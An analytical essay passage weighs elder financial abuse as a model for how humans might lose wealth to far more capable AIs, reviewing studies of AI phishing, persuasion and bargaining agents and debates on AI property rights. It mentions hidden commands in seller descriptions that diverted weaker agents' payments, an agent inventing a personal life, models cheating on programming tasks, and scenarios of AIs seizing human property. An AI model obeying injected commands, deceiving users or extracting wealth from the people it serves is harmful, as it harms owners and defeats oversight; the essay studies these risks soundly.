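The AI label probably misses many cases, because it depends on what a complaint contains. A woman who has spent months texting a romance scammer usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved. It notes that AI-related investment losses were $632 million across all ages, out of more than $8 billion in total investment losses. That gap fits the FBI's view, but it would also exist if most investment scammers still worked without AI.

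The label may also include cases where AI played no real part. A victim might mention AI only because a fake trading platform claimed to use it to pick shares. Even when a criminal did use AI, the complaint does not show whether the scam would have failed without it. The figures also cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not record the label for older people in 2023 or 2024.

Older people's AI-related complaints involved about $112,000 on average, almost three times the average for all their complaints. The type of scam, rather than AI itself, explains much of the difference. Across all ages, investment scams made up 71% of AI-related losses, and these scams tend to involve large sums with or without AI. The average investment complaint involved about $119,000, compared with $145,000 for those that mentioned AI. Distress scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative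 in trouble, accounted for only a little over $5 million.

### Phishing emails

Experiments can isolate AI's contribution better than complaints can. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on phishing emails written by the language model GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed with an expert method. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported a 54% click rate for both fully automated emails and those written by human experts. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because ordinary phishing emails got 19% to 28% in the first and 12% in the second, but AI seems to have caught up with human experts.

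*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

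The 11% result shows that some older people will click on an AI-written message, though a click is still several steps away from a loss. It does not show that older people are harder to fool than the people in the 2024 study, because that study used spear phishing (emails tailored to the recipient) and the older volunteers knew they were taking part in research about emails. Heiding and Lermen also sent no human-written emails for comparison, so their result cannot show whether older people click more often when AI writes the message.

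### Winning trust over a week

Romance scams need far more conversation than phishing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had coerced into the job. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found targets and won their trust by text. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. The researchers found that gangs were already using language models, but expect people to keep handling the final stage.

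In a test of how well a language model could win someone's trust, 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% (roughly four) when the human did. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener.

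Ten against four is a small difference, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their working day, not experienced scammers. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app is much less risky than sending money. Still, the result suggests that a week of steady attention from an AI can produce trust. Someone who lives alone and gets few calls might value that attention more than these volunteers did.

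AI could increase losses even if it were no more persuasive than a human scammer, because it makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose a gang spends $50 in labour courting each target for a month, and one target in 100 pays. Each success then costs $5,000, so people with small savings are not worth targeting. If AI cuts the cost to $1 per target, each success costs $100, and a pensioner with $2,000 in savings becomes a profitable victim.

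### AI against expert persuaders

The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), did not involve fraud. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

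| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

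Volume seems to account for most of the AI's advantage. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

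Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the participant thought the persuader had lied. This suggests that people can't safely rely on their own judgment to catch a swindler, although false claims about policy may be harder to spot than a scammer's story about a stranded nephew.

### Real donations and the difference from fraud

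In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after the chat. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

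These participants had agreed to join a study, the charity was real, and nobody could lose more than a bonus they had just received. A person who gives 60p after hearing accurate facts about vaccines has made a free choice, even if an unusually good persuader prompted it, but the same conversation would be fraud if the charity did not exist. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people to give small sums, but it did not test whether they would believe a false identity or keep a payment secret from their family.

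A request for £10,000 would presumably also meet more resistance than a request for part of £1. The victim would have more time to think, and her bank might question the payment. These obstacles may reduce the AI's advantage or just lower everyone's success rate, and the experiment cannot show which.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months later and offered them another £1, the earlier chats with the AI had no detectable effect on how much they gave. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This may be reassuring about elections, but it is less so about fraud, because a scammer needs the victim to believe him only until the payment clears.

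### Bargaining for rival owners

An AI can bargain for a rival owner without deceiving anyone. Two owners might each use an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, and one agent might be better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *The Automated but Risky Game* with electronic goods, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and tried to maximize profit. Both knew the retail price.

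The researchers compared deals between two copies of a strong model with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. Weak agents also made mistakes that a careful owner would not accept. Two of the weakest exceeded their budget in many deals, and some agents told the seller their budget when asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

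Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar test with real owners and real belongings. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade for 69 of its employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude beforehand what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents made deals without checking with anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it secretly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Haiku 4.5.

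| Experiment | When the weaker agent bought | When the weaker agent sold | Did its owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Paid 1% to 2% more | Received 7% to 14% less | No real owners took part |
| Anthropic | Paid $2.45 more, about 12% of the average price | Received $2.68 less, about 13% of the average price | Apparently not |

In one case, the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

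People missed the difference even though the survey showed them the results of all four markets side by side. In ordinary life, the bike's owner would see only the $38. But few people would look hard for a loss of $2.68, and the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of. They might have noticed the difference in a more valuable sale, such as that of a house.

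Owners could not easily make up for a weak agent by giving it better instructions. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the prices it got, once the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

Like the high fund fees described earlier, these losses would not count as fraud, but they could still be substantial. If a retired owner with $500,000 spent $30,000 a year through a weak agent that paid 2% too much, she would lose $600 a year. That is 0.12% of her wealth, which equals the highest estimated drain rate from elder financial abuse. If the agent paid 12% too much, she would lose $3,600 a year. The true cost would probably be lower, because much of what people buy has a fixed price. Selling property might be more dangerous, since a 14% lower price on a $400,000 house would cost its owner $56,000 in a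 single deal.

A capable agent can also protect its owner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents chose between restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses made up awards and reviews, spread scare stories about competitors, or hid commands to the agents in their descriptions. The strongest customer agents mostly resisted these tricks. Several weaker ones did not, and some hidden commands got them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

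Every model, even the strong ones, heavily favoured the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. The manipulation experiment measured who received the payments, not how much extra a weaker agent paid, so it provides no further evidence on the price differences in the table. But it suggests that an owner with a good agent could still lose to a seller who knew the agent's habits.

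### When nobody asked for the deception

In the clearest example of unprompted deception in these experiments, a harmless one, an agent in Anthropic's market claimed that it had been busy moving into a new home, apparently without being told to invent a personal life. In the policy experiments, some models made far more inaccurate claims than the human persuaders did, although the researchers had asked those models to persuade with information.

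Neither example shows an AI pursuing an aim of its own. Anthropic suspects that its agent was playing the part of a human online, and the inaccurate claims may have been mistakes. An agent in the same market bought 19 ping-pong balls for itself, but only because its user had told it to choose a gift. To count as evidence, an AI would have to mislead someone to get something that no person had asked it to get. These experiments did not test for that, so they don't show how common it is.

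### A much wider gap

The bargaining experiments vary one side's ability while holding the other's fixed, which the human evidence does not do, and they suggest that relative ability matters. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of one model, and the larger versions generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. If that pattern continued, a wider gap in ability would mean larger losses for the weaker side.

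But the size of the loss depended heavily on the situation. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was the weakest model, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when the seller was the weakest. A buyer who knows the retail price and can walk away has some protection even from a very capable seller, if she uses them. An owner selling an unusual house or a share in a private business has no such price.

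An AI that relies only on making more claims may also be limited by how much a person can read. In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and gained about 4 more points. If each further tripling added another 4 points, the next 4 would take around 114 claims, or roughly 5,900 words at the AI's usual rate. Reading that many words would take about 25 minutes, while the typical conversation lasted 14.

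However, a much more capable AI might not need more words. It might choose the one argument that works on a particular listener, or wait for an evening when she is tired and upset. The restricted AI did no better than coached debaters at the same pace, so the models tested showed no sign of such superhuman skill. It would be risky to assume that it will never appear, since AI-written phishing emails went from worse than experts' emails to equally good in about a year.

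The AI's lead in the policy experiments was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). This fits the idea that weaker listeners are easier to persuade, but knowing little about a policy is different from having a failing memory. None of these experiments compared people with and without cognitive impairment, so they cannot show how much worse an AI persuader would be for an owner with early dementia.

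They also leave out the close access that relatives and guardians have. The AI persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AIs' advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. An owner might, however, give an AI the access a relative has. Anthropic's employees let their agents commit them to deals without approval, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The company does not recommend using agents this way, but an owner who can no longer manage her own accounts may find it hard to supervise one.

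## Does the safety of retirees' property show that weaker owners can keep theirs?

The safety of retirees' property shows that a society can respect the wealth of a large group that has stopped working. It is weaker evidence about AIs, because some of the reasons people leave retirees alone may not apply to AIs. It also provides little evidence about fraud and undue influence, through which retirees already lose money while their legal rights stay intact.

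### Hanson's argument

Hanson compares humans to retirees in a forecast about brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In his scenario, ems do nearly all the work, typically run about a thousand times faster than humans, and double the economy every month or so. Humans live on their investments in that economy. Hanson thinks the ems could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not care to.

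Robin Hanson gives his reasons in a passage of *The Age of Em*, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a critical review, Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Humans start out owning everything from which the em economy grows, so as a group they could keep substantial wealth. People today don't seize retirees' property, partly because that would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and partly because they have direct social ties to retirees. Hanson thinks ems may be similarly reluctant if they share those systems with humans, or use closely connected ones, and if they keep many social ties to humans.

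Young workers also have a reason to protect the old, since they expect to grow old themselves, but ems don't expect to become human. Hanson answers that ems would retire too. After a career that feels like a century or two, an em's mind would become too inflexible to compete, so it may move to a slower life of leisure. Retired ems would face much the same dangers as humans and would be their allies in keeping society stable.

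The social ties are plausible for ems, which are copies of people and remember human lives, but less so for AIs trained from scratch. Hanson discusses ordinary robots in the same essay, but he makes the comparison with retirees only for ems. For most AIs, then, his argument depends mainly on shared law and finance.

### Assadi's version

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would lose something if property became insecure. His essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, relies on shared law and finance alone.

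Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder whether their property was next. People would then work and invest less, and the seizure would cost the other states more than they gained.

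His historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry and took peasants' crops. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot have caused all of this. And the Bolsheviks took property from people who ran factories and farms, which is more disruptive than taking it from people who do no work.

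Assadi applies the argument to AIs by imagining that humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C AIs in rising order of ability. If the others seize human property because humans are useless, the A AIs learn what happens to useless owners. The A AIs will have savings by the time newer models eventually make them obsolete too. They therefore have a reason to defend human property now, even if they don't care about humans and never trade with them.

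Assadi told Filan that he does not want to rely too much on the example of retirees, because people have special norms about the old. Respect for one's elders might protect a grandmother's savings without protecting an owner who is merely less capable than others. He also denies that respect for property is instinctive. He says hunter-gatherer bands used ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder to make successful hunters share their kills. If property depends on coordination and not on human feelings, AIs without those feelings could still respect it.

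This makes his argument depend less than Hanson's on AIs being like people, but he also loses the best real example of idle owners whose property is secure. Assadi acknowledges that the Alaska case is hypothetical, and Alaskans work, so they aren't idle owners.

Assadi's argument also requires many AIs of differing ability, none of which can manage alone. A single AI that quickly surpassed everyone would have no other powerful owners to reassure. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software progress, which could produce such an AI, at 5% to 10%. He estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% even if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

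### Whether owners need work to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, but they expect peace to come from trade. They argue that under current law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

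In their illustrative model, each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Enforceable contracts also let them make small trades that earn each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000, so continued trade is worth more than a successful attack.

That result depends on how much an AI values future gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and the AI would gain more by attacking a peaceful partner.

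Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep some value even after AIs become better at everything. An AI that can earn $10,000 an hour designing drugs loses money by spending an hour on work a person would do for $20. But they concede that if humans have nothing to offer, these rights "will generate no human safety". Selling land or other resources would help only until AIs had bought what they wanted.

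Most retirees sell little or no labour and still keep their property, which is evidence that owners don't always need to work to be safe. However, retirees also have votes and working relatives, which may be what protects them. Assadi's version is more relevant to idle human owners because it assumes that humans live entirely on what they own.

### Why people leave retirees alone

In online debates about the comparison, critics have offered three explanations for why retirees' property is safe. Young people expect to grow old, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against older people who already hold wealth and power. AIs will not become elderly humans and have no human parents, so perhaps only the third explanation applies to them, and much more capable AIs might find organising easier.

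Assadi replies that AIs have something like old age to worry about, because they can become obsolete. But developers might be able to keep upgrading an AI so it never becomes obsolete. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded as well. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, because developers can design them for it. If he is right, some AIs may never expect to need the protection that humans need.

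Assadi also doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly. Even rational parties can fail to agree when they hide their strength or cannot commit to keeping a promise. He argues that sharing code would not solve this, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. An AI invited to help seize human property would have to trust its partners not to turn on it afterwards. These problems are a good reason to expect many plots to fail, but humans would lose everything if one succeeded.

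A group can also take property through taxes. Suppose AIs gain political power and vote for a 5% annual tax on land. A human with $500,000 of land that earns 4% a year would receive $20,000 and owe $25,000. An AI with the same land could pay the difference from its wages. The law would treat both owners alike, but the human would gradually have to sell.

AIs living on savings would have a reason to oppose such a tax, since it would ruin them too. But a lower tax might attract much less opposition. Governments already tax property without making owners fear that they will lose all of it, so the worry about being next protects owners better against total seizure than against partial losses. Assadi himself expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property.

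### Cutting out unproductive owners

Filan's main objection is that AIs could remove idle owners without threatening productive ones. Property rights encourage people to work and invest, but humans who produce nothing would not respond usefully. AIs could adopt a rule that anyone who still does useful work keeps their property, which would protect the A AIs for as long as they had jobs.

Assadi answers that such a rule is bad for anyone who will one day stop being useful. The A AIs would have to think about what happens to their savings once they are obsolete, as well as their current wages. Filan agrees that this argument works if AI progress continues and today's workers expect newer models to replace them.

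The harder case is an AI that never expects to be replaced. Filan imagined such AIs making up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Assadi said that if the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay, which could cost more than the stolen property was worth.

Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option the conquerors of Alaska would not have. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple tasks. Neither could say how well the owners of valuable computers would protect them.

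This deterrent also depends on how much humans own. If humans held 2% of all wealth, seizing it would make the AIs about 2% richer, so they would lose more than they gained if the theft caused a panic that destroyed 10% of their own wealth. If humans held half, seizing it would double the AIs' wealth, and the same panic would not deter them. Humans would start out owning nearly everything, so the deterrent might be weakest while they were still rich. But AIs might still need human help in that period, which would give them another reason not to attack.

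Filan also suggested that people who worried about setting a precedent for more capable minds might stop killing pigs, in the hope that AIs would later spare humans. Few people have done so, and Filan believes most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. Assadi replied that pigs cannot take part in a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them. Those differences are real, but the example still shows that people can ignore a precedent that might one day count against them.

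### Small risks for fast minds

Caplan's objection is that ems would have many more chances to rob humans than young people have to rob retirees. If an em lives a thousand times faster than a human, one human year contains a thousand em years, or 40 generations of 25 years each. Suppose each generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. The risk over *n* generations is then:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

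Over 40 generations, this comes to about 18%. It rises to 33% after two human years and 87% after ten. Caplan's figure is around 40% a year, which implies about 100 generations a year. That would fit ems that ran even faster or had shorter generations.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He added that the em era might last only a year or two and that he could say little about what would happen after that. This clarifies his claim but does not answer the calculation. Caplan wrote again on Econlib, an economics site, that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and he asked Hanson where it was wrong.

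One weakness of the calculation is that it gives every generation the same independent risk, when the risk might depend on what kind of society the ems build. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk per generation is 0.01% or 1%, which keeps the average at about 0.5%. The risk in the first human year is then about 17%, almost the same as before. Over 20 years it is 54%, compared with 98% in the simple version, because humans might be safe for a long time if a stable society emerged.

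The 0.5% figure is also a guess, and the record of human retirees is too short to test it. Mass retirement is only a few generations old. Even if the risk of a general seizure were 10% per generation, there would be a 59% chance of no seizure in five generations. So the absence of such seizures in rich countries cannot show that the risk is low enough for minds that go through 40 generations in a year.

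Caplan does not expect ems to rob humans, because he thinks employers would copy only docile people. In another Econlib piece (2016), he wrote that humans would stay in charge if AIs had robot-like minds, and that the danger came from human-like ones. This creates a problem for Hanson, because the human-like minds that might feel attached to people are also the ones Caplan thinks might rebel.

Filan had a similar worry that didn't depend on AIs thinking fast. If each of many AIs had a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, one of them might eventually do it, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning too, but suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

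### What the abuse record adds

All these arguments are about expropriation. In one online debate about retirees, a critic objected that a single thief barely affects a social norm, so fear of weakening the norm would not stop him. A defender replied that laws deal with individual thieves, while the norm stops whole groups from deciding to take others' property.

That reply works only if the laws protect weak owners from individual thieves. The record of elder abuse suggests that the laws often don't, since few cases reach the authorities and few victims get any money back.

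Extraction also doesn't seem to make other owners fear they will be next. When a widow signs her house over to a dishonest carer, her neighbours' deeds remain valid and nobody stops investing. Older Americans lose billions of dollars a year this way, yet confidence in property hasn't collapsed. AIs could therefore respect property for the reasons Assadi gives and still take a great deal from humans, one owner at a time.

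Assadi notes that Amazon does not expropriate a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the company is far more sophisticated than he is. But the man could still lose his cart if he borrowed against it on terms he didn't understand, and the courts might enforce the loan.

Assadi also contrasts the seizure of Cherokee land under President Andrew Jackson with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy. Assadi says Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming, which might need only a tenth of their land, and to trade the rest for ploughs or training in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. He considers this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. The tribes would have avoided total expropriation but could still have lost about 90% of their land.

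Nearly every worker hopes to reach 80, but that has not been enough to make people stop elder financial abuse. Banks, police and courts still miss most of it. AIs might plan better for their own obsolescence, but the human record gives little reason to rely on that.

Older Americans lose on average at most about 0.12% of their wealth a year to financial abuse. This supports Hanson's claim as he stated it, that humans could keep substantial wealth as a group, since older Americans do. Even if people with dementia, about a tenth of those over 65, held a tenth of the wealth and suffered all the losses, they would lose about 1.2% of their wealth a year, which is still less than a 4% return.

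But this evidence is about human thieves. Most relatives and carers could take money and choose not to, often out of affection or conscience, and Assadi does not assume that AIs would have either. Most retirees also have no cognitive impairment, so their safety as a group is only partly evidence about cognitively weaker owners.

For individuals, it matters more that a few victims bear most of the losses. A woman who loses her savings gains nothing from the rising wealth of other people her age. Today she may still have a state pension or help from a working child. In the economy Hanson describes, neither she nor her children could earn a living.

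## What does the pattern predict for human owners facing far more capable AIs?

If courts keep enforcing property rights, the record of elder financial abuse predicts that humans would lose wealth mainly through deals they approved and agents they appointed, and that many would not notice. It is much weaker evidence about how fast they would lose it. The highest estimated rate of loss, about 0.12% a year, comes from a population in which most owners have no cognitive impairment and their relatives, bankers and judges can usually follow what a thief has done. With far more capable AIs, most human owners might be at a cognitive disadvantage, and the people protecting them might not be able to follow what an AI had done.

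### Which features should carry over

Five features of elder financial abuse could carry over, and each yields a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| Feature | Prediction for human owners | Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss through valid consent | Most of the wealth AIs extract leaves through transfers the owner approved | Courts enforce signed agreements, and accounts are hard to break into | Most losses come from hacked accounts or forged records |
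| Loss through trusted agents | The largest losses per case involve AIs with standing authority over someone's money | Nobody capable checks the agent's work | Owners who use AI agents keep as much as similar owners who don't |
| Victims who do not notice | Owners with poor results are about as satisfied as owners with good ones | Owners see only their own results | Owners spot bad deals unprompted when the stakes are high |
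| Slow recovery | Owners get little back once assets have moved | Assets move faster than banks and courts act | Firms or courts routinely return most of the money |
| Dependence on a capable third party | Losses depend more on who watches the account than on how clever the owner is | The third party can recognise a bad payment and stop it | Owners with no such protection lose no more than others |

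Like elderly victims, human owners facing far more capable AIs seem very likely to lose wealth through legally valid consent. A thief who persuades an owner to sign gets a title that courts will defend, and a more persuasive thief can get more signatures. But a very capable AI might find it easier to break into accounts than to talk people out of their money, and its thefts would then look more like burglary than elder abuse. Courts could also widen what counts as undue influence, for example by requiring an explanation for any large transfer from a human to an AI, as English judges can for large gifts to trusted people.

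It is more disputed whether trusted AI agents would be dangerous. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the person who hired it. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* argues that the large economics literature on this problem has not found smarter agents to be worse, all else equal. The models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest losses. Hanson suspects that a rich twelve-year-old choosing people to manage her wealth would do better if the available agents were more capable.

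A reply on the forum LessWrong, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, gives examples of child rulers whose agents betrayed them. Richard III was the official protector of the young Edward V of England and deposed him. The ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. On this view, Hanson's argument works only where institutions or rivals can punish a disloyal agent. But a commenter objected that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, so the examples are weak evidence unless children lost their thrones more often.

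Economic models may not settle the matter either. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson concluded that these models rarely consider agents more intelligent than the people they serve. If so, the absence of evidence that smarter agents are worse is only weakly reassuring.

The evidence on elder financial abuse partly supports both sides. Thieves seldom needed to be clever, but the largest average losses involved people with legal authority over the victim's money, and supervision was often weak. This suggests that supervision matters more than the agent's intelligence, at least until the agent becomes so capable that nobody can supervise it.

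Like elderly victims of financial abuse, human owners facing far more capable AIs should easily fail to notice losses, because people can miss a loss even when their memory is good. An owner with a weak AI agent may not know what a better agent would have paid. Services that published what other people paid could remove much of this ignorance.

Slow recovery is the least certain of the five. Many elder cases fail because of family loyalty or memory loss. Neither would be much of an obstacle for a healthy 40-year-old cheated by a company's AI, and the company might be able to pay. She would still have to show that her consent was not real.

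If the AI worked for nobody, a human owner it harmed might have no one to sue. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property could help, since an AI with assets would at least have something to pay damages from.

The owner's dependence on a capable third party should be the part of the pattern most likely to hold. Firms might still be able to see and stop payments, but a much more capable AI could mislead them about which ones to stop. A bank that recognises a crude scam today might find nothing wrong with a 300-page investment contract. A rule that needs little judgment, such as a three-day wait on payments above $10,000, would still apply no matter how good the argument for paying at once. An AI could wait out the three days, so such a rule would work best against schemes that depend on haste.

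### Why the human case could be worse

Most older people are cognitively unimpaired, but all humans would be impaired relative to far more capable AIs. About a third of older Americans have dementia or mild cognitive impairment. If they owned a third of older Americans' wealth and suffered all the losses from financial abuse, they would lose about 0.4% of their wealth a year on the highest estimate. That may be a better starting point for humans among AIs than the 0.12% for older Americans as a whole, but it would still be too low if AIs were more skilful than the typical person who steals from an older relative.

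Far more capable AIs would also outmatch the kinds of people who protect older owners. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans probably couldn't tell which AI proposals would cheat them. A daughter who reads her mother's bank statements helps because she can recognise a strange payment, but she adds little if she can't follow the transaction either. A judge might have to choose between two explanations that he cannot evaluate.

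The same page describes a city that legally belongs to mice, which make its decisions by running over a board marked with the options. It predicts that the human residents would end up with nearly all the power, regardless of the law. The mice are an extreme case of owners who hold title without control. But a person with mild cognitive impairment can often read a contract, hire a lawyer or turn down an offer, which mice can't do. Whether human owners would be more like the mice or that person depends on how wide the gap in ability between humans and AIs becomes, and the evidence on elder financial abuse includes no gap nearly as wide as the one between people and mice.

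If many households used copies of the same AI agent, the pattern of losses would change as well as their size. A son who robs his mother can't use what he learns to rob a million other families, but an AI that found a flaw in the agent could exploit it against all of those households at once.

Suppose each of 1,000 owners has a 0.1% chance of losing everything in a given year. If the risks are independent, about one owner a year loses everything, and an insurer can compensate her out of everyone's premiums. If the risk comes entirely from one shared flaw, nothing happens in most years, and then all 1,000 lose everything together. The average loss is the same, but no ordinary insurer could pay 1,000 such claims at once. Decades without a loss would be poor evidence that the shared flaw did not exist. However, a bank is more likely to notice thousands of identical contracts than one odd cheque,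 so an AI that copied a method widely might get caught sooner.

### Why it could be better

Developers may be able to design AI agents to be loyal, which families can't do with their relatives. An AI has no gambling debt or car loan to pay off, although it could have other aims that conflict with its owner's. Agency law already requires human agents to be loyal, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses that law and the economic theory of agents to analyse the problems AI agents raise.

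Commenters on *On Owning Galaxies*, another LessWrong post, disagreed about how reliable this loyalty would be. One saw a strong possibility that future AIs would follow their developer's published specification, as a good remote worker follows instructions, and that money could then keep its value. Another replied that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they have not really adopted the rules. The first commenter agreed that today's models are not fully aligned, but thought the same approach might succeed later.

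A third objection in that discussion was that a company might align its AI with the company's interests at everyone else's expense. The evidence on elder financial abuse makes this a serious worry. A financial adviser can serve his firm faithfully while selling his client a bad product, and an AI that obeyed its developer perfectly could do the same to its users.

Owners could also hire AIs to protect them. A woman with a weak grasp of contracts could have a capable AI read each one before she signed, replacing human protectors who could no longer keep up. In the simulated market described earlier, the strongest customer agents mostly resisted dishonest sellers. But a protector is also a trusted agent, and it might come from the same company as the AI it is checking. Hiring protectors from rival developers would reduce that risk, as long as they did not share the same weaknesses.

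Computers can log transactions in far more detail than families do. When a mother signs away her house at the kitchen table, nobody records what her son told her first. If an AI persuaded her instead, a log could preserve the whole conversation and show whether it lied, threatened her or hid the price. This would solve much of the evidence problem that defeats elder abuse cases. A log would help less if the AI told her only true things but chose them skillfully, because the conversation would look like honest advice.

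Refusing to deal is another defence, and it doesn't depend on being clever. An owner who buys a broad fund and keeps it for 30 years never has to bargain with a better-informed trader. She pays the same price for her shares as everyone else. But she depends on the company that runs the fund, and if she has no wages, she will eventually have to sell some of her shares to buy food, housing and medical care.

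Humans can prepare while they still understand the arrangements they are making. Older people often miss this chance, because decline is gradual and they tend to underestimate it. Far more capable AIs might be easier to see coming. Owners could put their wealth in trusts that pay an income but don't allow anyone to sign the capital away, which is roughly the arrangement that kept Liliane Bettencourt's L'Oréal shares from Banier. Governments could require independent audits of AI agents before people come to rely on them. But the restrictions that protect a trust also make it hard to change, so its assets might be badly out of date after a few decades of rapid growth.

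### Will capital keep its owners rich?

Owners could also fall behind without anyone cheating them. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares humans to the landed aristocrats who owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries, those aristocrats had become minor players, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

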